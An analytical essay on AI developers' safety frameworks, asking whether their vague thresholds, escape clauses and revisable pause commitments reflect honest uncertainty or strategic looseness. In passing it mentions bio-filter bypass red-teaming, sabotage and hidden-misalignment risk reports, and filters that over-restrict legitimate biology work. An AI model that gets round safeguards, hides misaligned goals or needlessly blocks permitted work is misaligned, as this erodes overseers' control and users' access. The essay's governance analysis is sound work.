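# Honest Uncertainty or Strategic Vagueness in AI Safety Commitments

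## Safety frameworks and the ways their wording stays open

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous abilities it will test its most capable models for, and which protections it will apply to prevent severe harm if the tests find them. The most common of these abilities are helping to make biological weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and automating AI research. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for such abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI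 and NVIDIA.

Much of the wording in safety frameworks is loose. OpenAI's central promise in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is that it won't release its more dangerous models until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it gives no figure for how much is sufficient. A company could write that sentence because nobody yet knows how much is enough, which is the honest-uncertainty reading. It could also write it for strategic reasons, because a loose promise leaves room to release a model on schedule or improves the company's reputation without fully committing it. A third, less clear-cut possibility is motivated judgement, where people at the company sincerely believe the convenient answer, partly because it is convenient.

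All of these explanations fit the same wording, so rereading it won't distinguish them. The evidence has to come from how companies revise these documents, where they are exact, and what they do when a model approaches a threshold.

### From threshold to decision

Most frameworks have an if-then structure. If a model can do something dangerous, the company must have certain protections before going further. OpenAI's framework shows the steps most clearly.

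A safety framework starts with a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which the company owes stronger protections. OpenAI tracks three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds in each. A model is "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. In biology, for instance, a model is High if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools they had in 2021, in creating known biological or chemical threats. A model is "Critical" if it opens a new kind of route to severe harm, one with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, one way to qualify is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems with no human involved.

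Before each release that the framework covers, OpenAI runs automated evaluations with pass marks set in advance. It can add slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. A score above the pass mark doesn't by itself establish that the model has crossed the threshold, because OpenAI's formal judgement on this, called the determination, also rests on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

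If OpenAI rates a model High, it must have safeguards in place before release and security controls during development. These measures might include training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, limiting who gets access, and protecting its weights (the files that would let a thief run it). A Critical rating also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

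The documents are quite plain about who makes the final decision. At OpenAI, the company's leadership appoints the members of an internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides what to do, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster", and the board may reverse the decision afterwards. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, "make the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on what to deploy. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, but need the approval of both only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies'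 models already pose. Outside reviewers comment on some of Anthropic's risk reports but don't make the decision.

METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks, and conditions for halting development in eight. Anthropic has changed what it commits to do if a model reaches a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy tied each level of capability to required protections and committed it to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. For each threshold, the current policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and, separately, more ambitious measures for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following.

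### What the law now requires

Publishing a framework used to be purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, now requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one, and the framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses. New York's RAISE Act will add a similar duty on January 1, 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In Europe, companies that sign the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act agree to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. GovAI notes that the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for all three pieces of legislation.

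OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded by keeping their legal documents somewhat separate from their main safety frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, while the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". Anthropic likewise deals with statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. A company's best-known promises may therefore be in a different document from the one it wrote for the regulator.

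### Five kinds of openness

The plainest kind of open wording is the vague term, and the standard example is "sufficiently minimize". OpenAI lists possible safeguards in an appendix but says not to read them as a definitive checklist. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post by an outside critic, objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". That is a little harsh, because OpenAI does commit to choosing how to measure each safeguard and how effective it must be. But it makes those choices separately for each deployment, so readers can't tell from the framework alone how effective a safeguard will have to be.

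A placeholder is a requirement whose content the company leaves for later. OpenAI's table of safeguards has one for models at the Critical level. The entry lists no safeguards. It begins "Until we have specified safeguards" and requires a halt to further development, which is a strict default. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. By September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, so it now needed to specify the missing safeguards.

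Other passages are open because they leave questions for people to decide. The duties of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Any rule requires such calls, so discretion isn't suspicious in itself, but this office notably combines it with the power to approve decisions to develop or deploy models and to propose changes to the policy. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases about whether the framework covers a model.

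An escape clause lets a company relax a commitment under stated conditions. The clearest one is in OpenAI's 2025 text, and it concerns rivals' releases. Suppose another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements in that area, on three conditions:

- OpenAI assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
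- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to back that up.

An outsider could easily check the public acknowledgement. The comparison with the rival is harder to check because the rival may have disclosed little about its own protections. Only OpenAI assesses the overall risk, and that assessment becomes easier to pass in the situation the clause describes, because once a dangerous capability is available elsewhere, loosening one company's safeguards adds less to the total risk. OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom. The condition does set a minimum, but that minimum depends on what the careless rival did. Anthropic has also had a clause about rivals, in different terms.

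Finally, a company can revise the whole text. OpenAI and Anthropic both call their framework a "living document", and METR found provisions for updating in all twelve policies, more than it found for thresholds or halts. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. At OpenAI, the advisory group recommends changes and leadership decides. Anthropic had issued nine versions by July 2026, five of them since that February. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI is rewriting its framework as well. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's reason is that a document mostly dating from 2023 no longer fits the systems it builds. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety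 cases for frontier AI training* still described a framework for its newer training practices as work in progress.

The power to revise the document affects every commitment in it, because even a strict and exact promise lasts only as long as the current version. The companies haven't hidden this. An insider, speaking personally, wrote in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that "Anthropic has always had the ability to revise the RSP". The insider also conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself to the mast.

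### Vagueness and ambiguity

People use "vague" and "ambiguous" interchangeably, which causes trouble for this subject. A vague term has one meaning with a fuzzy boundary, while an ambiguous term has several separate meanings. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, give "tall" as an example of vagueness, because everyone knows what it means but there is no exact height at which it starts to apply. Their example of ambiguity is "harmful", which might refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. Many words are both. Even if "harmful" is taken to mean emotional harm, it can still be unclear whether a given case counts.

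"Sufficiently minimize" is vague. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is an example of ambiguity. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, described AI that could compress two years of progress into one. After readers raised the point, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in April that this could mean doubling the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. In an example that Anthropic now prints in a footnote, a normal year brings 3 times more computing power and a 3-fold improvement in algorithms, so 3 × 3 = 9 times more "effective" scale. Two such years in one would give 9 × 9 = 81. If researchers instead became twice as productive, and this doubled the pace of algorithmic progress while computing power grew as before, the year would bring 3 × 9 = 27. A model could therefore meet the threshold in the second sense while falling far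 short of it in the first.

Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1, about five weeks after version 3.0. Once somebody notices an ambiguity, the company can often repair it easily by adding a sentence that says which meaning it intended. Vagueness is harder to repair because the company has to choose a line and then defend it. Even with the ambiguity removed, the threshold still depends on whether it is "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up. In July 2026 Anthropic revised the definition again, remarking that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

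Ambiguity can also affect small points of procedure. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days after the end of its policy's three-month interval, and it called the definition of that interval ambiguous. It had also replaced some placeholder test tasks without amending the policy's text, although one reading of the policy would have required an amendment.

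### Precision and stringency

A commitment's precision is how well an outsider can tell from its text whether the company has kept it. Its stringency is how much it demands. The two vary independently, as a handful of real commitments show, so a precise promise can be weak and a vague one can be strong.

| | Demands little | Demands a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Precise** | Anthropic will share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. | OpenAI will halt development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards for it. |
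| **Vague** | OpenAI will have third parties evaluate some models "when available and feasible". | Anthropic, if clearly ahead with a highly capable model, will delay until there is a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained. |

OpenAI's halt only partly fits its cell. "Halt further development" is fairly exact about what must happen, but OpenAI itself determines when the halt is triggered and does the specifying that ends it. Anthropic's "strong argument" is the reverse case. It could delay the company by months or hardly at all, depending on who judges the argument and how hard they push.

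A commitment's precision is easiest to confuse with its strength when the commitment uses numbers. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. If "thousands" were changed to "millions", the definition would be just as precise, but the framework would cover much less. Anthropic's July 2026 revision made a similar change. The policy had required the company to share fully unredacted risk reports with all staff who hold regular clearance, and it now requires sharing them with at least 200 people. Anthropic cites the sensitivity of some of the information and the company's growth, and all regular-clearance staff still get a version with minimal redactions. The new rule requires less than the old one but is about as easy to check, for instance in the outside compliance review that Anthropic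 commissions roughly once a year.

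## Why developers say the science cannot yet support precise promises

Measuring whether an AI model would help somebody make a biological weapon is much harder than counting how many employees have received a report, and developers say this is why their most important promises are loose. Anthropic made this argument when it announced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, the insider who conceded that the old policy had looked more binding than it was, made the argument in more detail in a personal post. According to GovAI, he led the development of version 3.0.

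Developers argue that current tests often can't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one, so a company that makes exact promises now may bind itself to the wrong thing. The evidence is strong for the claim about tests and mixed for the claim about promises. But even if both are true, a company can be exact about what it will do while it is still unsure of the facts.

### The zone of ambiguity

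Anthropic hoped in 2023 that its capability thresholds would make clear when it had to strengthen its safeguards, and that a model reaching one would provide evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act. It now reports that pre-set capability levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had passed it.

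Anthropic's main example is biology. Its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk from a given model is low. But passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high, either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

The problem is that most of the quick tests are sets of questions. If a model can't answer questions that working virologists can, it probably can't coach a beginner through the work, so a bad score is decent evidence of safety. A good score is harder to interpret, because much laboratory work depends on manual skill that people learn by practice. Models no longer get bad scores. One of the researchers behind a large laboratory trial noted in an essay (METR, 2026) that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own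 specialties. Anthropic reported that Claude went from below expert level on a virology test to comfortably above it within a year.

The same thing has happened with automated AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold in that area. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

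### What a large laboratory trial found

The obvious way to resolve the uncertainty is to test whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. Anthropic says it supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" (one in which people do physical experiments) and that the results remain ambiguous. It doesn't name the trial, but the most likely candidate is the one reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), published the same month as Anthropic's statement. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, funded that trial with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit, and describes the plan in *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*. The match isn't certain, because Karnofsky called the results of Anthropic's trial "forthcoming" six days after the date on the Hong paper.

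The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Everyone worked without instruction on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use routinely.

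The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed them, as did five without it. That difference is far too small to be meaningful. The result surprised almost everyone, including the people who ran the trial.

| Share completing the three central tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
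|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by biology experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

People with AI did somewhat better along the way. About 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI makes a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. AI could therefore make beginners about a quarter less likely to succeed, more than two and a half times as likely, or anything in between.

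The range is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had really doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, a trial this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The result could also be misleading in either direction. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, so more practised users might have gained more. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, which removed obstacles that a real attacker would face.

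Tests done entirely on computers suggest that AI helps beginners a lot, whereas the laboratory results suggest it was at most a modest help in mid-2025. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with AI had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly, and their accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. Given this conflicting evidence, Anthropic's description of its position as ambiguous seems fair.

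Short release schedules make this worse. According to METR's essay, companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and planning a release. The trial took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running, so its results described models that the companies had already replaced.

The essay gives developers less support for treating this ignorance as unavoidable. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as building a leading biology benchmark. The author thinks the main shortage is of people who can run such trials, and suggests running them about every six months, possibly with pooled money from AI companies. So the uncertainty comes partly from biology and partly from how much the industry chooses to spend on finding out. The companies deserve some credit for funding one large trial, but they could do a good deal more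 at a cost that is small for them.

### Karnofsky's argument against rigid promises

Uncertain tests make exact promises difficult to write, and Karnofsky argues that such promises can also be harmful. A company writing a commitment for future models has to guess what those models, and the world around them, will be like. A commitment based on a good guess makes it harder to do the wrong thing later, but one based on a bad guess makes it harder to do the right thing. The less confident a company is in its guess, the more it should worry about binding itself.

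Karnofsky then describes the effects of a bad guess, using examples from inside Anthropic. Under the old policy, the company had to meet a security standard that strongly emphasized preventing the theft of model weights. Staff concentrated on a handful of measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems, which make weights hard to steal because the files are very large. Karnofsky thinks those limits were a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

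Karnofsky expects staff who have to carry out a requirement they find unreasonable to work hard at satisfying its wording and lose sight of its purpose. He also expects a backlash against safety work in general if policies impose large burdens for small reductions in risk.

Under the old policy, if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed certain higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow its work unilaterally. Karnofsky thought this could do the company extreme damage with little benefit to the public. As a result, he writes, there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He believes Anthropic's decisions were reasonable, but says he felt this pressure himself and would rather it didn't exist. GovAI's researchers accept that the old policy created this incentive and note that it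 could give the public a misleading picture of the risk.

This is unusually good evidence about what happens inside a company, since Karnofsky worked closely on the policy and the admission is unflattering. But it also supports a change he had spent about a year pushing for, so it isn't disinterested. His view that nobody made an unreasonable call is weaker evidence than his report of the pressure, because people swayed by pressure would probably still think their calls were reasonable.

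Karnofsky's testimony doesn't really support vague wording. The pressure he describes came from attaching a drastic consequence to a threshold that left room for argument. Anthropic relieved that pressure in the 2026 rewrite by softening the consequence, but it could also have tried to make the threshold harder to dispute. A vaguer threshold with the same consequence would have made things worse by leaving more room for argument. More precise wording would also have helped staff who disagreed about the security standard. Karnofsky recalls that some thought it required protection even against sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights, while others thought it set a much lower bar.

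Part of Karnofsky's case also has little to do with ignorance. The old policy's higher levels seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers. He is fairly sure that Anthropic couldn't achieve this in time without pausing, perhaps for years, and he doesn't want it to pause alone. Anthropic's announcement similarly cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". A company in this position knows what the promise would require and has decided that it can't or shouldn't keep it. That may be a good reason to make a less strict promise, but the honest-uncertainty reading has to explain why the promise is imprecise.

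### What outside researchers add

Researchers outside the companies describe many of the same difficulties. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find "a notable lack of stable scientific consensus" in the field and attribute this to the speed of technical change. They contrast AI with industries that have exact limits on risk. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable.

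Limits on risk combine how bad an outcome is with how likely it is, but AI developers mostly use capability thresholds as a stand-in. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a company mainly learns from a model's capabilities that some harm is possible. How likely the harm is also depends on who wants to cause it and what other obstacles they face. Without that information, a company will struggle to say how strong a safeguard needs to be, which helps explain a phrase like "sufficiently minimize".

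The paper gives less support to the idea that missing science explains loose practice in general. Ziosi and colleagues sort open problems by whether they come from a lack of scientific consensus, a conflict with established risk management, or a failure to carry out what people already agree on. Of the seven problems they list under scope and objectives, they attribute four to failures of implementation, three to conflict with established methods, and none to a lack of consensus. These are planning questions, where science probably matters least, so we can infer little about biology tests from the tally. But developers can't expect better science to fix all of the looseness in their frameworks.

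### Being exact about something uncertain

A company that doesn't know how dangerous a model is can still state how unsure it is and what it will do about that uncertainty. There are several established ways to do this, and some already appear in developers' own documents.

One option is to give a range. Hong and colleagues couldn't settle how much AI helps beginners, but their interval of 0.74 to 2.62 shows how uncertain the answer is. A company can then set a default rule for what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. For example, a hypothetical company might tolerate models that make beginners up to twice as likely to succeed at laboratory tasks. It could promise to apply stronger safeguards unless a trial rules out a doubling, with the whole interval below 2. Or it could promise to apply them only if a trial demonstrates at least a doubling, with the whole interval above 2.

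| 95% interval from a trial | "Act unless ruled out" | "Act only if demonstrated" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.6 (invented) | No new safeguards | No new safeguards |
| 0.74 to 2.62 (Hong and colleagues) | Stronger safeguards | No new safeguards |
| 2.2 to 5.0 (invented) | Stronger safeguards | Stronger safeguards |

The rules give different answers only when the interval includes 2, which is the zone of ambiguity in this example. They are equally precise, and an outsider could check either against the published result. To choose between them, the company has to decide who bears the burden of proof, and further research in biology won't settle that.

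In practice, Anthropic has defaulted to caution. It applied stronger safeguards against biological misuse when it could no longer rule out the risk. When it found its judgements about automated AI research becoming too subjective, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that the reports wouldn't depend on those judgements.

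A safety margin works in a similar way. If testers think they might be underestimating a model's ability by as much as a factor of three, they can set the pass mark at a third of the level that worries them. Greater uncertainty means a larger margin. Anthropic's early policy had a numerical margin, but the company later dropped it, explaining that its techniques couldn't give "confident buffer predictions". Setting a margin does require an estimate of how large the error might be, which is difficult to make. But a company willing to trigger safeguards early can set a generous margin without predicting the error exactly.

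Probability words can also be precise if their author defines them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports summarise climate science for governments, uses a fixed scale. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. The panel separately grades its confidence in each finding, so it can report that something is probably true but that the evidence is thin.

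Developers already grade risk in words. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that pervasive, severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the company raised its verdict on misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the same document. Readers can tell from these words that the assessed risk rose, but they can't tell by how much without knowing what range each word stands for. A commitment that used the words as triggers would also need those ranges.

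Forecasters can provide numbers even where nobody can run an experiment. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful. Their estimates of biological risk also narrowed notably after they saw each other's forecasts and the results of the trial they had tried to predict. This agreement doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, and forecasters had badly overestimated how many people would finish the trial. Still, a company could use estimates like these to choose a figure for its default rule, and revise the figure when the estimates change.

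Other promises don't depend on the science of testing, because they concern the company's own conduct. GovAI's researchers suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or board approval before deploying models above a certain level of capability. They think these promises would cost relatively little. A company knows how many people it employs and whether its board has approved a deployment, so scientific uncertainty can't explain why such promises are missing or loose.

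A company can set an exact goal even for research whose outcome it can't predict. In February 2026 Anthropic set out to build an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters. The method had to match or exceed the combined findings of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* give the original wording, which includes a target date of January 1, 2027, a way of judging success, and an admission that the company had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding. Anthropic reported completing the goal on October 6, 2026. It judged its own success, and these goals are explicitly not hard commitments. But the example, which came out of the same rewrite that Karnofsky led, shows that one company could combine an exact target with an honest statement of doubt.

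An exact commitment can be wrong, or can guarantee very little. The expectations for the laboratory trial were wrong by a wide margin, so a threshold based on them would have been in the wrong place. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 has the second problem. It stated that safeguards are adequate "only if" the company's Grok model scores within set limits on certain benchmarks. This makes a good score necessary but not sufficient, so a model could score well and still have inadequate safeguards. Three critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called the sentence precise and correct but said that it "guarantees essentially nothing". Karnofsky's worry about compliance with the letter applies especially to wording like this.

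### A vague clause rewritten

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, also criticises a clause that would be easy to rewrite. The clause, from Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, covers cases where a model sets off an alert in testing and the safeguards the company has ready may not be enough. The response plan then "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" until adequate safeguards are available.

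As Collman and colleagues observe, the word "may" leaves the company free to carry on with both while it considers its own safeguards inadequate. No conduct would break the clause. A default rule for the same situation might read like this:

> If a model sets off an alert, the company will not deploy it or train it further until either three named outside reviewers each put the probability that the model has reached the critical level below 5%, or the safeguards listed for that level are in place and have passed the tests listed with them. If neither condition holds after 60 days, the company will announce this publicly.

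A company can write and follow this rule without knowing whether the model is dangerous. If the reviewers can't agree or the tests are inconclusive, the hold stays in place. The 5% is a choice about how cautious to be, and a company that thought it too strict could write 20%. An outsider could check that the reviewers gave their estimates, that the safeguards passed their tests and that the announcement came on time.

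Some of the original difficulty remains. The company might choose lenient reviewers, and their estimates could all be wrong in the same direction. The rule also requires a list of safeguards, which a company may be unable to write for a model several years away. Anthropic says it left its higher safety levels largely undefined in 2023 for this reason. This seems to be the best argument for a placeholder, but a company can still set an exact default in the meantime, as OpenAI does by requiring a halt until it has specified its safeguards.

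The rewritten clause is also much stricter than the original, and a developer might object that this is the real disagreement. But a clause can be exact without being strict. For example, the company could promise to publish, within 60 days of an alert, whether it is continuing, who made the decision and why. A company worried about limiting its options could make that promise without knowing anything more about the model. Uncertainty can therefore justify a less demanding commitment, but it rarely requires a company to use the word "may".

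### Whether uncertainty calls for stricter promises

Collman and colleagues argue the opposite, that if nobody can tell how dangerous a model is, a careful developer should require more evidence before going ahead. They reviewed five frameworks from December 2023 to March 2025 and found that none adequately allowed for tests that miss a real danger. OpenAI's, for instance, let the company investigate further and overrule a test that seemed to have raised a false alarm, but gave it no way to notice when a test had missed a real danger. They write that a company in that position "ought to make highly conservative downstream decisions".

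Collman and colleagues also reject ignorance as a reason for leaving a risk out of a policy, though they would accept an argument that the risk is below some stated percentage. Anthropic's policy at the time made no commitments about highly persuasive AI, on the grounds that the company didn't yet understand the capability well enough. Collman and colleagues want companies to put a number on their uncertainty even if the number is a guess, since a 20% chance of disaster calls for very different behaviour from a 2% or 0.2% chance. They note that NASA frequently publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would halt. They say they can only guess at the mixture of honest mistakes, habit, motivated reasoning and cynicism that keeps AI companies from doing the same.

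The three authors believe that if anyone builds superintelligent AI at the present level of understanding, the most likely outcome is disaster. That naturally makes the burden of strict rules look small to them. But the argument requires only that a missed danger be much worse than a false alarm, not that disaster be the most likely outcome.

The natural reply is that false alarms also do harm, as when safeguards against biological misuse get in the way of biologists. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that interviews suggest safeguards often restrict benevolent use. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported in August that Anthropic had cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology.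 A pause hurts a company far more than an overcautious filter does. Karnofsky thinks that a company that paused alone on weak evidence would look deluded and alarmist, and that its rivals would benefit. Any rule to act unless the risk is ruled out also has a practical problem. Models now pass nearly all the quick tests, so the rule could apply to every new model indefinitely and would stop distinguishing between them.

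Elementary decision theory shows what the two sides disagree about. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *M* the harm that acting would prevent if it is, and *F* the cost of acting if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a company should act whenever the probability of danger is above 1%. But if rivals' models would make most of the harm possible anyway, so that acting alone prevents only a tenth of it, the ratio falls to 9.9 and the company should act only above about 9%. Collman and colleagues emphasise how much harm a missed danger could do, while Karnofsky emphasises how little of that harm a single company could prevent by pausing. A company could calculate a threshold from either view and publish it, even though others would dispute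 it.

The result of the calculation also depends on the measure. Anthropic says it put its stronger biological safeguards in place "at reasonable costs", so for filters *F* is fairly small and a modest suspicion is enough to justify them. For a pause, *F* is very large. A developer could therefore promise safeguards with a small *F* on suspicion and reserve a pause for stronger evidence, with an exact trigger for each. A large *F* is a good reason to set the trigger for a pause high, but it doesn't explain leaving the trigger undefined.

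Karnofsky's answer to this is probably the best argument for leaving at least one promise open. He accepts that it could sometimes be right for a company to pause alone, and says he has private notes on when. But he has "very low confidence" that he could write those circumstances down as a workable rule, because they depend on the political situation and on who would find the evidence convincing, as well as on the model. No safety margin or laboratory trial would remove this uncertainty. A company can still make a precise promise to explain itself afterwards. According to Karnofsky, if Anthropic goes ahead with high-risk systems under the new policy, it must use its Risk Report to compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of relevant competitors and describe what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation.

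## Why critics say imprecise wording serves the companies

Karnofsky is in effect asking outsiders to trust that Anthropic will know when to pause, without a written rule to hold it to. Some of the company's critics thought the 2023 policy gave them such a rule, but Anthropic withdrew it in 2026. They conclude that a company gains trust as soon as it publishes a safety framework, and gives up very little in return if nobody can later show that it broke its promises.

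### How a loose promise pays

Researchers who worry about AI are more willing to work for a company that has promised to be careful, and lawmakers may see less need to impose rules. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) collects many of the critics' statements. In one, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic's senior staff "benefitted hugely" from the impression that the policy was binding, because it gave them "social license to work at Anthropic".

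Some simple arithmetic shows how imprecision makes a promise cheaper. Suppose a company promises to pause under some condition. Let *q* be the probability that the condition arises, *K* the cost of pausing, *R* the damage to the company if outsiders can show that it broke its word, and *d* the probability that they can show it. When the condition arises, the company can pause at a cost of *K* or carry on at an expected cost of *dR*. If it simply picks the cheaper option, the promise costs it on average

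*q* × min(*K*, *dR*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *K* is 100 and *R* is 200. With exact wording, *d* might be 0.9, so the company would lose 180 by breaking the promise, and it pauses. With loose wording, *d* might be 0.1, so the company would lose only 20 by breaking the promise, and it carries on. The loose wording reduces the company's loss from 100 to 20, but the promise no longer affects what the company does.

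This argument is incomplete, because a loose promise would earn little trust if the audience understood how small *d* was. Critics also have to show that people took the promise to be firmer than it was. That claim needs evidence, though it is plausible, since few people read a long policy closely and many probably rely on what employees tell them.

Exact wording doesn't fully protect the audience either, because a company that can revise its policy can remove a promise before the condition arises and so never break it as written. The dispute over whether Anthropic promised to pause is mostly about this ability to revise.

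### What Anthropic said about pausing

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to comply with the safety procedures. Those procedures were partly undefined, but the sentence is fairly clear about what would happen if Anthropic couldn't meet them.

In its original 2023 proposal for these frameworks, which Karnofsky helped develop, METR advised developers to allow for an exception in case others rushed ahead. A developer using the exception was supposed to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that "their scaling is no longer safe".

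Anthropic's 2024 policy had a clause that applied if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. In that case, "Anthropic might lower its Required Safeguards", on the grounds that it would add little to the danger. Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. Mowshowitz compares the tone of Anthropic's earlier exceptions to "in case of emergency we might have to break glass".

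The 2024 clause applied only if a rival moved first. The 2026 rewrite dropped the general promise to pause alone, and Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is now willing to reach a dangerous threshold before anyone else. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the company still says it will delay if it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model.

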